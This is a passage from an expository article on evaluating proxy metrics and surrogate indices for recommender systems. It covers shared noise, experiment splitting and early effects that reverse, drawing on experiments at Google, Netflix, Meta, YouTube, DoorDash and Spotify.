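3. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

proxy quality = Cov(N, P) / √(Var(N) × (Var(P) + V)) = r / √(1 + V/Var(P)).

Here r is the correlation between the true effects, called the latent correlation because nobody observes those effects. V/Var(P) is the noise-to-signal ratio, which compares the random error in one experiment with the real differences between experiments. V is inversely proportional to the number of people in the experiment, so the best proxy can depend on the experiment's size. The table compares two invented proxies.

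| | Latent correlation | Noise-to-signal ratio | Proxy quality | Proxy quality with 16 times as many people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy A | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Proxy B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

Proxy A is much better aligned with the outcome than proxy B, but in the smaller experiment A's estimates are so noisy that B is the better guide. A becomes the better guide once the experiment is a little over twice its original size.

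If the true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, the estimated effect on the proxy has the same sign as the true effect on the outcome with probability 1/2 + arcsin(proxy quality)/π. This is 76 per cent for a quality of 0.73 and only 60 per cent for 0.30.

Google's experts chose three metrics they believed were relevant to long-term satisfaction. On tests held out from the fitting, these scored 0.26, 0.17 and 0.03, although Tripuraneni and colleagues describe even the last as intuitively reasonable. A combination of the metrics, with weights adjusted to the size of each test, scored 0.30. Choosing the weights is like choosing shares for an investment portfolio, because two metrics that rise and fall together add little to each other. Under the bell-curve assumption, a score of 0.30 still implies the wrong sign in about 40 per cent of tests, though many of those would involve effects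 close to zero.

The method assumes that the effects in past and future experiments come from the same distribution. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but they found no significant evidence against it in Google's data. It is plausible for the next small change to the same recommender, but much less plausible for a policy trained to maximise the proxy. A good record in past tests therefore supports the intervention claim for ordinary changes but only weakly supports the optimisation claim.

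In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2025) compared 70 metrics across more than 300 experiments at Google, using daily active users in the last week of a 30-day experiment as the outcome. The metrics that most often showed a significant effect tended to be the least correlated with that outcome. The researchers therefore combined several metrics into a proxy that gave the best available compromise between the two properties, then tested it on more than 500 related experiments that ran in the six months after they built it.

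The proxy showed a significant early effect in 72 per cent of the experiments that later had a significant effect on daily active users, compared with about 40 per cent for early daily active users. The proxy was never significant in the opposite direction to the later outcome, and this happened in under 1 per cent of experiments in the researchers' other analyses. This test is more convincing than one on the data used to build the proxy, because the relation had to hold in new experiments. The team still refits the proxy every five to six months in case the relation changes. However, the long-term outcome was daily active users in the fourth week, which measures visits rather than satisfaction.

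### What 95 per cent agreement means

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* covers 1,098 test arms at Netflix, each a group of members who received one version of a personalisation algorithm. The study used the simplest kind of surrogate, an autosurrogate, which is the short-run value of the long-term outcome itself. The long-term outcome was a daily measure averaged over 63 days. The researchers predicted this average from the first 14 days, using weights learned either from the same members before the test or from a similar test. The predicted and observed effects led to the same statistical conclusion about 95 per cent of the time.

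One reason for the high agreement is that the first 14 days are part of the 63. If a change raises the outcome by 1 unit a day for the first 14 days, the total turns negative only if the change lowers the outcome by more than 0.29 units a day for the remaining 49. The 14-day and 63-day averages also share the random error from those first 14 days, so they would have a correlation of √(14/63), or 0.47, even if members' behaviour were pure chance and each day were unrelated to the last. Comparing the first 14 days with the last 14 would have been a harder test.

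Also, about 79 per cent of the 63-day results were not significant, so a procedure that always answered "no effect" would have agreed with that many of them.

The reported 95 per cent agreement is not quite consistent with the other published figures either. The index showed no significant effect in about 86.5 per cent of arms, and so showed one in about 13.5 per cent, while the 63-day results showed one in 21 per cent. The two must therefore have differed in at least 7.5 per cent of arms and agreed in at most 92.5 per cent. Either the 95 per cent is a generous rounding or one of the shares is wrong. The figure is worth checking against the study's counts of each combination of conclusions before relying on it.

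Precision and recall are more useful for judging the proxy. Suppose Netflix launches every arm with a significant gain, and 100 arms had one at 63 days. The index had a recall of 65 per cent, so Netflix would have launched 65 of those arms if it had used the index instead. The index's precision was 79 per cent, so Netflix would also have launched about 17 others. None of the arms it would have launched using the index had a significant loss at 63 days. Some of the disagreements were probably due to random error in the 63-day results, not just in the index. The average difference between predicted and observed effects was close to zero, but large differences were more common than in a bell curve.

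The study argues that faster testing would more than make up for the missed gains. Netflix could run up to four times as many tests if each took two weeks instead of two months, and about 53 per cent more would be enough to offset the loss. This assumes that the extra tests would be as good as the present ones and that their gains would add up. The calculation is reasonable for a company that wants the largest total gain in its metric. It is less useful for verification, because the missed changes may have something in common. If the index tends to miss changes whose benefits build up slowly, more two-week tests will miss them too.

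Practitioners at other companies also think well of autosurrogates. Sigerson and colleagues describe a workshop where participants from 15 platforms and four universities spent eight hours discussing and revising propositions the organisers had drafted. Their standard problem was to predict how a change in ranking would affect daily active users after six months, given seven days of data. The result is a summary of expert opinion with supporting examples, so it is weaker evidence than a systematic analysis of experiments, but it covers companies that publish little.

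The participants broadly agreed that an autosurrogate is often hard to improve on. They mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the same decision as the long-term result, which is an easier test than accurately estimating the effect. They also said autosurrogates do poorly in some cases, such as rare events like travel bookings, new products, and outcomes with no obvious short-run version. Some definitions of long-term satisfaction belong in this last group. A service can ask for a rating today and again in six months, but it cannot measure today how much someone will regret following a chatbot's advice.

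### How shared noise creates false relations

Past experiments can make a worthless proxy look good even when every experiment was properly randomised. Suppose Netflix tests a change that does nothing. By chance, the group that receives it contains slightly more enthusiasts, who click more and cancel less often. The test will show small gains in both clicks and retention. In another test, the control group may have more enthusiasts, and both effects will look negative. Over hundreds of such tests, estimated effects on clicks will predict estimated effects on retention, although no change affected either. Statisticians call this correlated measurement error.

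A simulation by Tripuraneni and colleagues shows how large the distortion can be. Each row of the table gives values for a proxy and a long-term outcome across many experiments.

| | Covariance | Variance of each | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| Random error | 0.014 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| Estimated effects | 0.016 | 0.03 | 0.53 |

The first two rows add up to the third. An analyst who sees only the estimated effects will find a correlation of 0.53, although the true correlation is 0.2. The example is exaggerated, but in Google's real data the random errors in many proxies had a correlation of about 0.6 with the errors in the long-term outcome.

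Running more experiments of the same size only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong correlation, so reducing the error takes larger experiments. With ten times as many people in each, the random error would have a tenth of the variance and the observed correlation would fall to 0.28.

Sigerson and colleagues describe a placebo test that reveals the problem. A team takes the data from its past experiments and randomly reshuffles which people count as treated. The reshuffled experiments have no true effects, so any relation between the metrics must come from shared noise. In the simulated example, the placebo correlation would be 0.7. If the placebo experiments show as strong a relation as the real ones, the real ones are poor evidence for the proxy.

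Shared noise alone would also produce one of the patterns that Zito and colleagues found. Among experiments in which the later effect on daily active users was not significant, the estimated effect was still positive on average when the proxy was positive. They take this as a sign that following the proxy will help on average, which may still be true.

### Removing the shared noise

The most direct correction is to estimate the noise and subtract it. The covariance of the random errors in two metrics can be estimated from the differences between people within each experiment. In the simulated example, subtracting the second row of the table from the third leaves a covariance of 0.002 and variances of 0.01, which gives the correct correlation of 0.2. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (2024), by Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, provides estimators of this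 kind, which Netflix used to build a new proxy from several metrics. A company that kept only the average results of its experiments usually cannot make this correction, because estimating the noise requires data on individual people.

Experiment splitting avoids having to model the noise. The team randomly divides the people in each experiment into two halves, then measures the effect on the proxy in one half and on the outcome in the other. Both halves received the same change, so the true effects are the same in both, but if one half happens to include more enthusiasts, that doesn't affect the measurement in the other. In the example, the covariance across halves is 0.002, which is the correct value.

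A simple regression across the halves still underestimates the relation. The true slope is 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. Because each half contains only half the people, the random error in the proxy now has a variance of 0.04, so the regression gives 0.002/(0.01 + 0.04), or 0.04. The team can fix this by measuring the proxy in both halves and dividing by its covariance across them, which is 0.01, the variance of its true effects.

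Other remedies have more serious drawbacks. A team can use only its most reliable metrics, but it may then leave out a metric through which changes affect the outcome. It can use only the experiments with the largest effects, where noise matters least, but it must then assume that small changes follow the same pattern as large ones.

### Judging a proxy by its decisions

A company mainly needs a proxy to choose which changes to launch. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) therefore ask how much a north star metric would have gained if Netflix had decided all its past tests by a given rule, such as "launch the version with the largest significant gain in the proxy".

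The obvious method, applying the rule to the past tests and adding up the estimated gains of the winning versions, gives too high a total because a winning version has usually been lucky as well as good. This is called the winner's curse. Shared noise makes it worse, because a version that was lucky on the proxy was probably lucky on the north star too. Suppose two proxies are equally easy to measure. A good proxy has a covariance with the north star of 4 in true effects and 1 in noise, while a measure of clickbait has a covariance of 1 in true effects and 6 in noise. The obvious method uses the totals, 5 and 7, so the clickbait measure ranks higher.

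Chou and colleagues again separate the data used for choosing from the data used for measuring.

1. Randomly divide the people in each test into, say, ten groups.
2. Use nine groups to choose the winning version according to the rule.
3. Measure that version's effect on the north star in the tenth group.
4. Repeat until each group has served as the tenth, then average the results.

The estimate is slightly too low, because each decision uses only nine tenths of the data, but it ranks the two proxies correctly.

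They applied this method to 123 Netflix tests, comparing the company's existing proxy with the new one built from several metrics. The best rule was to launch the version with the largest gain in the new proxy, as long as the gain in either proxy was significant. They estimated that this rule would have increased the total gain in the north star metric by about 33 per cent, and Netflix adopted it.

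The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive but not strong. Chou and colleagues also tried several other rules that they do not report, and the best of many estimates is likely to be partly lucky, even when each one is free of the winner's curse. They reasonably argue that the change was easy to make and the possible gain was large. That is a good reason to adopt a proxy, but a team that wants to know whether the proxy tracks satisfaction needs stronger evidence.

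### When the proxy and the outcome disagree

Sometimes a team can observe both the proxy and the outcome during a test, but the outcome is too noisy to settle the decision. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, combines the two:

blended effect = a × effect on proxy + (1 − a) × effect on north star.

The weight a depends on the size of the test and on how well true effects on the proxy have predicted true effects on the north star. Chou estimated it from 15 Netflix tests with 50 arms, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the north star. About 60 per cent of the arms had a significant effect on clicks, but only about 25 per cent had one on plays.

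| People per arm | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million (the median test) | 52% | 48% |
| 25 million | about 10% | about 90% |

Chou estimates that the blend would have increased plays at least as much as either metric alone at every test size in the data. Splitting the tests gave almost the same relation between clicks and plays as the raw estimates, so shared noise was not a serious problem in these very large tests. But plays are only a step closer to satisfaction than clicks are. Netflix's reward function includes plays as one signal of satisfaction, so even a perfect relation between clicks and plays would not show that plays track long-term satisfaction.

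Chou's simulations also show that a larger test can make a proxy more misleading. If a change affects the proxy but not the north star, a small test may miss the effect, while a large one will detect it and lead the team to launch the change. In the simulation's main setting, the true effects on the proxy and the north star have a correlation of 0.8, and the test is meant to give a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. These settings imply that, with 1,000 people in each arm, a team relying only on the proxy would launch 28 per cent of the changes that do nothing for the north star. With 20,000 in each arm, it would launch 45 per cent, and the share approaches 50 per cent as the test grows. A team that doubts its proxy should therefore measure the north star itself in its largest tests, where it has the best chance of detecting an effect.

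### Learning surrogates from long experiments

A company could avoid the confounding in usage logs by learning its whole surrogate index from experiments. Participants in the workshop preferred this approach where possible, but said many organisations have too few long experiments. A company needs at least as many experiments as the index has surrogates, and in practice many more, because most changes have small effects that are hard to distinguish from noise.

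Long experiments are also unrepresentative. Teams tend to end ordinary tests early when the effects are large in either direction, and they reserve the longest tests for their most important changes. Obviously bad changes rarely run for months. A company therefore has more evidence about what happens after a proxy rises than after it falls, and has to assume the relation is the same in both directions. Even one long experiment can show that an index is badly wrong, and participants thought a few were worth running.

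Meta uses past experiments as instruments, according to Sigerson and colleagues, who cite a 2026 case study by Day and colleagues. An instrument is a source of variation in the surrogate that is unrelated to hidden causes such as free time. Random assignment provides such variation. Meta fits a model to many of these experiments, shrinking the coefficients to keep the estimates stable, and uses it to predict long-run changes in new ones. This method is open to what economists call the weak-instrument problem, in which shared noise can bring back the relation found in ordinary usage data when each experiment shifts the surrogate only a little.

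In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) predict a long-term effect directly from early effects. They used 196 experiments at the food delivery company DoorDash, each with one or more metrics. To predict a new experiment's day-55 effect, they find past experiments whose effects followed a similar path from day 6 to day 19. They then fit a regression of day-55 effects on early effects within that group and apply it to the new experiment.

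Because each data point is an experiment, the method can estimate how effects develop while a change stays in place. In the earlier example of content and fed-up members, the loss grew from 2.4 points after one week to 8.6 points after 26 weeks. If the effects of past algorithm changes had grown in the same way, a regression across experiments would multiply a first-week effect by about 3.6 to predict the 26-week effect.

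In DoorDash's data, Hartog and colleagues also found evidence against the usual assumptions of surrogacy and comparability. If both held and the relations were linear, the same rule would link control groups' early averages to their day-55 averages and early treatment effects to later ones. The two rules differed significantly (p = 0.00002). In about 77 per cent of roughly 1,000 further tests, experiments with similar early effects followed a detectably different rule from the rest. This fits the workshop's view that a surrogate works best within one class of experiments.

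To evaluate the method, they repeatedly trained it on earlier experiments and predicted the next 50. It was more accurate than surrogate methods based on the average outcomes of treatment and control groups. They could not compare it with the standard surrogate index, which needs data on individual people. The result is promising, but the early effects used for prediction and the day-55 effects were measured on the same customers. If the treatment group happened to contain more enthusiastic customers on day 19, it probably still did on day 55, so the method may partly be predicting persistent noise. The mathematical case for the method assumes that experiments are large enough to make this noise negligible. Measuring the early effects in one half of each experiment's customers and the day-55 effect in the other half would show how accurate the method is without this shared noise.

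So far these methods use surrogates to judge changes that engineers have already designed. Zito and colleagues also took several metrics that correlated with daily active users but were too narrow for their proxy, and added them directly to Google's machine learning systems. They say that several of the resulting launches improved users' long-term experience, but they give no figures. Long tests of those launches would provide direct evidence on the optimisation claim.

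## Long-running experiments that compare early and late effects

Most tests of online services end within two weeks, so they measure only early effects. The most direct way to check an early result is to leave the change running and measure again months later. This is expensive, but Sigerson and colleagues count at least seven platforms that have tested a single feature for three months or longer. The table lists the main comparisons of early and late results, each relative to people who did not get the change.

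| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sends fewer, more relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent is higher after a year |
| Facebook removes some content-quality rules | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Activity is lower after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time is higher after three months |
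| Bing shows worse search results | People put more effort into each search | People visit less often |
| Google changes its search advertisements | Willingness to click on them starts to shift | It approaches a new level over about three months |
| Pinterest adds badges | Daily active users up 7% | Up 2.5%, in a test of more than a year |

### Four early results that pointed the wrong way

In one test, Facebook filtered notifications so that people received only relevant ones. At first they spent less time on Facebook, but after a year they were spending more than the control group. A team that trained a notification policy on time spent in the first few weeks would have gone back to sending more notifications. Facebook also claimed a gain in user satisfaction in the title of its 2022 post about the test, but the result that Sigerson and colleagues report from it concerns time spent.

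Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a similar change that made notifications fewer and more varied and raised engagement rates. A higher rate is weak evidence of a benefit, because dropping notifications that people rarely open can be enough to raise it. Suppose people open 20 of every 100 notifications, and Instagram drops the 50 least appealing, of which people opened 4. The rate rises from 20 to 32 per cent, while openings fall from 20 to 16.

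Facebook also tested what happens when quality goes down. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes its "minimum integrity holdout", a random group of users whose feeds Facebook ranked with fewer quality rules. The rules against clickbait and "ads farms" mattered most. After a month, the group was more active by most measures, and its impressions (items shown) were up by about 0.4 per cent. After two years, the group was less active overall, though the paper does not give the size of the fall. The one-month result comes from an internal Facebook document, and the two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz.

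After YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent at three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above the level in a holdout. A three-week test would therefore have counted against the change. Cunningham and colleagues take these results from a 2017 book by John Doerr, which quotes Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president of engineering. Goodrow's own 2021 post for YouTube reports a 0.5 per cent rise in watch time over two and a half months, which is compatible with the book's account, but does not mention the early fall.

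The same post is weaker evidence for another supposed reversal. In 2012 YouTube added watch time to a system that had relied on clicks, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues cite the post as evidence that retention rose in the long term after this change. However, the post reports only the fall in views and the company's belief that viewers would get more value.

Earlier work had shown that people whose searches succeed tend to use a search engine more, but this was only a correlation. In *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, Song, Shi and Fu (2013) examined what people did when researchers deliberately made results worse on Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Users refined their queries more to complete the same task, but gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

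This could mislead a team that used queries as its proxy. Suppose a person visits 10 times a month and makes 2 queries per visit, 20 in total. Worse results raise this to 2.4 queries per visit, and the monthly total to 24. Later the person cuts back to 8 visits, and the total falls to about 19. The service was worse the whole time, but the query count fell below its original level only at the end. The number of visits would have been a better proxy because it never rose.

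### How Google measured what people learn from advertisements

Google's search advertising team wanted to measure ad blindness, a gradual decline in people's willingness to click on ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) report in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that running an ordinary A/B test for longer did not work well. Showing more ads immediately changes the number of clicks, and the size of this effect varies with the season and with other updates to the system. Those variations can hide the slower change in people's habits. The team found it basically impossible to remove the variations with a statistical model, so it changed the design of the experiment.

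The first solution was to show both groups the same advertisements for a period after the test. Any remaining difference in their behaviour must then come from what they saw earlier. This gave reliable results, but only once the test was over, which could take several months.

The second solution measures learning while it happens. Google recognises returning browsers by their cookies, which are small files stored in the browser. One group of browsers gets the new advertising every day. Each day, Google also picks a fresh random group from the browsers that normally get the old advertising and shows them the new advertising for that day only. Both groups see the new advertising on the same day, so any difference in how often they click reflects what the first group has learned.

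Suppose, with invented numbers, that Google goes from two advertisements per page to three. People used to click on 3 per cent of advertisements, which made 6 clicks per 100 searches. People who are new to the change click on 2.4 per cent, which makes 7.2 clicks, an immediate gain of 20 per cent. People who keep seeing the extra advertisements gradually become 20 per cent less willing to click. Hohnhold and colleagues found that exponential curves with a common learning rate fitted ten different changes reasonably well, so let the learned change after t days be

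−20% × (1 − e^(−t/30)).

| Days with the new advertising | Learned change in click rate | Total change in clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +20% |
| 14 | −7.5% | +11% |
| 42 | −15% | +2% |
| 90 | −19% | −3% |

Even a six-week test would show a gain in this example. But if the team already knew the learning rate, it could calculate that people complete 37 per cent of their learning in two weeks. It could then divide the two-week estimate of −7.5 per cent by 0.37 to predict a final effect of about −20 per cent. This prediction would be wrong if people learned about the new change more slowly. In Google's studies of advertising on phones, the learned effects were still growing after many weeks.

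Because of these studies, Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile pages by about half over two years, and the team reports that both users and the business benefited. Google also built models that predict learned effects from the quality of the advertisements, and used them to define a new objective for judging experiments. This objective is a proxy based on long experiments, so it has much better support than one based on a team's guess.

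The evidence is still limited because there were few experiments. Each one usually took about three months and supplied a single data point, and several tested similar changes. If a team tests its model on one held-out study while near-copies of that study remain in the training data, the model will seem more accurate than it is. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore recommend accounting for these similarities when testing a model, and choosing models that people can interpret. Their own models do not cover changes to page design, which they found much harder to understand.

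Cookies could also distort the results, since a browser drops out of its group when its owner deletes them. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that advertising quality reliably predicts the learned effects, which would be surprising if a quirk of long-lived cookies caused them. They also found that the size of a change was sensibly related to the size of its effect. These findings are good evidence against cookie distortion in the results for clicks on advertisements.

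The researchers expect much of the method to work for other long-term changes in behaviour, but it would be harder to apply to a recommender that learns from each person's viewing history. If a streaming service compared members who had used a new algorithm for six months with members who got it for one day, the two groups would see different titles. The comparison would then mix changes in the people with changes in their recommendations.

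### Effects that shrank or grew

Pinterest tested badges, the small marks on an app's icon that signal something new. Badges increased daily active users both early and late in the experiment, but the early effect was almost three times as large. The early result was enough to show that badges increased visits, but it could have led a team to the wrong decision if they were weighing the extra visits against the disruption to users, or against another change whose benefits grew slowly.

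Other effects grow over time. When YouTube made its home page recommendations more varied, more people watched at least one video a day, and the gain grew over more than four months. In an advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop said that a change to social media ranking can take around a month to produce half of its long-term effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a one-week test will capture only 15 per cent of it. With the same random error per person, detecting this partial effect would take about 45 times as many people as detecting the full one. A week without a significant change in daily active users is therefore poor evidence that the ranking change has no long-term effect.

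Some of the longest experiments compare ranking by predicted engagement with feeds that are mostly in chronological order. Time spent on Facebook fell by 3 per cent after ten days with a mostly chronological feed, and was still falling when the experiment ended. In a longer version in 2020, time spent fell over three months by an average of 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram. At Twitter, people in a holdout group that began in 2016 and had chronological feeds saw about 38 per cent fewer tweets a day. Engagement-based ranking evidently increases long-term use.

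These experiments compare whole ranking systems, so they don't show what a policy trained on engagement alone would do. For example, the share of Facebook impressions from untrustworthy sources was 70 per cent higher in the chronological feed than in the usual feed, probably because the usual ranking also included quality rules.

### Why effects change over time

An effect reverses when a slower effect works against the immediate one and eventually outweighs it. If the immediate effect is a, the opposing effect eventually reaches b, and τ sets how slowly it builds up, the total effect after t days is

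a − b(1 − e^(−t/τ)).

In the advertising example, a is 20 points, b is 24 and τ is 30 days, so the effect becomes negative after 54 days. If b is smaller than a, the effect shrinks but keeps its sign, as it did with Pinterest's badges. A change that only matches films to tastes more accurately may have no opposing effect, which would help explain why many early results hold up.

Novelty is a common reason that a measured effect changes in the first few days of an experiment. People try a new feature out of curiosity and then lose interest, so the early effect is larger than the long-term one. When a layout changes, experienced users are slower until they get used to it, so the early effect is too small. One platform in the workshop ignores the first few days of data for this reason, but some participants thought novelty seldom changed the final decision.

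Learning and loss of trust take longer. The proxy records a click on a misleading headline immediately, before the person finds out that the article is poor. The disappointment affects whether the person clicks next time or comes back at all. This probably happened with Facebook's clickbait, and it resembles what Song and colleagues observed at Bing.

A service can also run out of good content. Suppose a member would love 30 of the titles in a catalogue, and the old algorithm finds one a week while a new algorithm finds three. The new algorithm does better for ten weeks but then has none left to find, while the old one continues to find one a week until week 30. A test would show a gain in week 5 and a loss in week 15, although both algorithms eventually find the same 30 titles. A single late measurement can therefore mislead too, so a team should also compare the totals over the whole period.

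Participants in Sigerson and colleagues' study named three kinds of change whose early effects are more likely to reverse. The first is a change to how a service ranks content by quality or relevance. The second is aggressive charging in games, which raises revenue until players leave. The third is a price change when customers book far ahead, because a price that makes people book earlier can look like one that makes more people book.

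Training on engagement can change the quality of what people see, even if no engineer intended it. Many participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop had found that content with higher predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, and a 2019 analysis at Facebook found the same. YouTube, however, reports no evidence that "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, are more engaging on average, and says that flat-earth videos get relatively few views.

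Both could be right, because a ranking system favours the most engaging items, not the average ones. Another Facebook analysis found that posts users considered bad for the world were more common than average among posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 per cent. A policy trained to maximise engagement would spread such posts further. This policy is among the changes most likely to reverse, even if its designers consider it an ordinary ranking improvement.

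### How often reversals happen

Sigerson and colleagues' participants agreed that the published literature exaggerates reversals because surprising results are more interesting, and most were not worried about them. Microsoft's experience supports this view. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) could not find any experiment in which a significant result in one direction became significant in the other. This is a strict criterion, since it excludes effects that go from clearly positive to slightly negative. Netflix's comparison of 14-day and 63-day results was also reassuring, but it covered only two months, and Facebook's quality holdout was still more active than the control group after one month.

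Sigerson and colleagues also concede that systematic public evidence is scarce. Because companies tend to end tests early when the effects are large, they normally abandon a change that reduces watch time in its first three weeks and never find out whether it would have done good later. YouTube's demotion of trashy videos is a known reversal only because the company kept it running. Published cases make reversals look more common than they are, but early stopping leaves some undiscovered, and nobody has measured which bias is larger.

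Even an accurate average reversal rate would be a poor guide to a high-risk change. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes. 950 are ordinary, and 1 per cent of them reverse. The other 50 alter the quality of content, and 30 per cent of them reverse. The average across all the changes is about 2.5 per cent. If a policy trained on clicks belonged with the 50, its risk would be 30 per cent, and a team that relied on the average would underestimate it by a factor of twelve.

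### What holdouts leave out

Nearly all these experiments measure activity or revenue. When watch time recovers after three months, people are watching more but may be no better off. Kleinberg and colleagues model this possibility with content that hooks people.

A few holdouts have included survey questions. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions". The number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction was 0.5 per cent higher with the changes than in a holdout. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users who had the changes and a group that had gone without them for six months. If half the respondents came from each group, the survey had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, so any average effect was probably small. Some people may still have been affected much more,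 since a 1 per cent average change can come from a 10 per cent change for a tenth of users. An internal Facebook document calls measures of sentiment "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

In an unusually long experiment, Facebook kept advertisements out of the feeds of a random group of users for nine years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), in *Experiment Registration for The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, estimated how much 53,083 users valued Facebook by offering them money to give it up, using a method that gave them no reason to misstate the amount. They found no significant difference in how much users with and without advertisements valued Facebook. People may not mind the advertisements much, or useful discoveries may make up for the annoyance. Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, says that the researchers found this experiment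 by chance in a holdout group Facebook already had. Other companies could likewise survey satisfaction in holdout groups that they keep for other reasons.

The service may change during a long test, so the early and late results may not measure the same thing. Over two years, Facebook probably revised the quality rules that its holdout lacked. The early gain and the later loss may therefore result from different sets of rules, and the delay may not be the only reason for the reversal. To separate the two explanations, Facebook could have turned off the current rules for a new random group after two years and compared that group's first month with the original group's first month.

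The mix of people in a test also changes over time. A short test mostly includes frequent users, because others may not visit while it runs. Suppose 40 per cent of users visit every week and a change makes them 2 points more satisfied, while the other 60 per cent visit every few months and become 2 points less satisfied. A one-week test will show a gain of almost 2 points. After six months, when everyone has visited, the average effect will be a loss of 0.4 points, even though nobody's reaction has changed. The company could have anticipated this reversal by reporting results separately for frequent and occasional users.

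Finally, a holdout of viewers cannot fully capture how a change affects creators. If YouTube demotes tabloid videos for everyone except a small holdout group, creators have less reason to make them. The holdout group will then also find fewer new tabloid videos, so the comparison will miss that part of the effect.

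## What the logs of deployed systems can and cannot show

Most companies have run few long experiments, but every service keeps logs of what its users do. Engineers can search these logs for early behaviour that predicts heavier use months later, then reward the system for producing that behaviour. The search is inexpensive and may turn up proxies that nobody would have guessed. But it finds only correlations, so the intervention and optimisation claims need other evidence.

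### From logs to a reward at Google

In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) used this approach on a recommendation platform with billions of users. They treated more frequent visits as a sign of a better long-term experience and looked for behaviour that came before visits increased.

1. They took 20 weeks of logs and selected 2 million people who at first visited rarely. By the end, about 2.3 per cent of them had become frequent visitors.
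2. They measured several kinds of behaviour, including how many topics each person explored, how often they went back to the same item, how much of each item they finished and how soon they returned to the home page.
3. They trained a model to predict, from behaviour in the first four weeks, who would become a frequent visitor.
4. They divided people into six groups by how many items they had consumed in the first two weeks, and repeated the prediction within each group. Topic diversity and the time between visits to the home page were consistently among the best predictors.
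5. They trained recommenders with rewards for these two behaviours and tested them on live users.

If we pick one person who became a frequent visitor and one who did not, the model in step 3 gives the first person the higher score 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Within the six groups, the figure falls to between 57 and 63 per cent. So although everyone started as an infrequent visitor, the model's scores partly reflected how much each person already used the service.

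Wang and colleagues argue that a behaviour is more likely to be a cause if it predicts well in many different groups. This test helps to rule out false relations that appear in only some groups, but not those produced by a hidden cause present in every group. For example, a growing interest in what the platform offers would lead people both to explore more topics and to visit more often.

The diversity reward uses entropy, a measure of how widely a person's attention is spread. If pᵢ is the share of someone's items over two weeks that belong to topic i, then

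diversity = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

reward = ordinary reward × exp(5 × change in diversity),

where the change is the difference that the new item makes. Suppose someone has watched 15 cooking videos and 5 football videos. A video on a new topic then earns 2.3 times its ordinary reward, another football video earns 1.2 times and another cooking video earns 0.93 times.

The example also shows a mismatch between the reward and the logs. Entropy rises when people take up new topics and when they divide their attention more evenly. The people who became frequent visitors took up more topics, but they divided their attention less evenly because they concentrated on a few favourites. The reward increases with both kinds of change, so it favours football over cooking for someone who mostly wants cooking.

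Even so, the live tests went well. The diversity reward improved a measure of overall enjoyment and a proxy for long-term visiting, and the gains grew during the test. The home page reward gave an item 11 times its ordinary reward if the person soon came back to the home page and properly engaged with something there. Under this reward, people visited more often, especially those who had visited rarely, and they consumed more satisfying items. Wang and colleagues show the sizes of these gains only in graphs.

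Because the tests were randomised, confounding in the logs cannot explain their results. The results support the two new policies, at least on visits, but they are weaker evidence that the search that produced the policies was useful, because the researchers tested only the behaviours it had selected. If rewarding a rejected behaviour would have worked equally well, the search added nothing.

### Spotify's model of listening habits

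*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2024) describes how Spotify designed a podcast recommender from a hypothesis instead of searching through many behaviours. The hypothesis was that people benefit when they form a lasting habit with a particular show. The system estimates how likely someone is to listen now, how listening would change their relationship with the show, and how much more they would listen to it in future. Spotify calls the models that make the last estimate stickiness models.

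People often don't stick with the shows they are most likely to try. Suppose someone who tries a show listens for half an hour, and someone who makes it a habit listens for another 20 hours.

| | Chance of trying it | Chance that a try becomes a habit | Expected hours per recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show A | 20% | 5% | 0.30 |
| Show B | 10% | 30% | 0.65 |

A system trained on immediate listening would recommend show A, while Spotify's would recommend show B.

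Following one show at a time also reduces the noise. Maystre and colleagues compare measuring one recommendation's effect on months of total listening to measuring one unhealthy meal's effect on lifelong health. In their illustrative offline experiments, the narrower model needed up to 120,000 times less data than a generic one.

In one A/B test, the new system increased listening time attributable to recommendations by 81 per cent over 60 days among the people it affected. Some of this gain may have replaced other listening. If recommendations accounted for 1 of a person's 20 hours, an 81 per cent increase would add at most 0.81 hours to the total, and nothing if other listening fell by the same amount. A larger experiment is more informative because it measured outcomes for the whole app. It found significant improvements, although Spotify had changed only a small part of the app.

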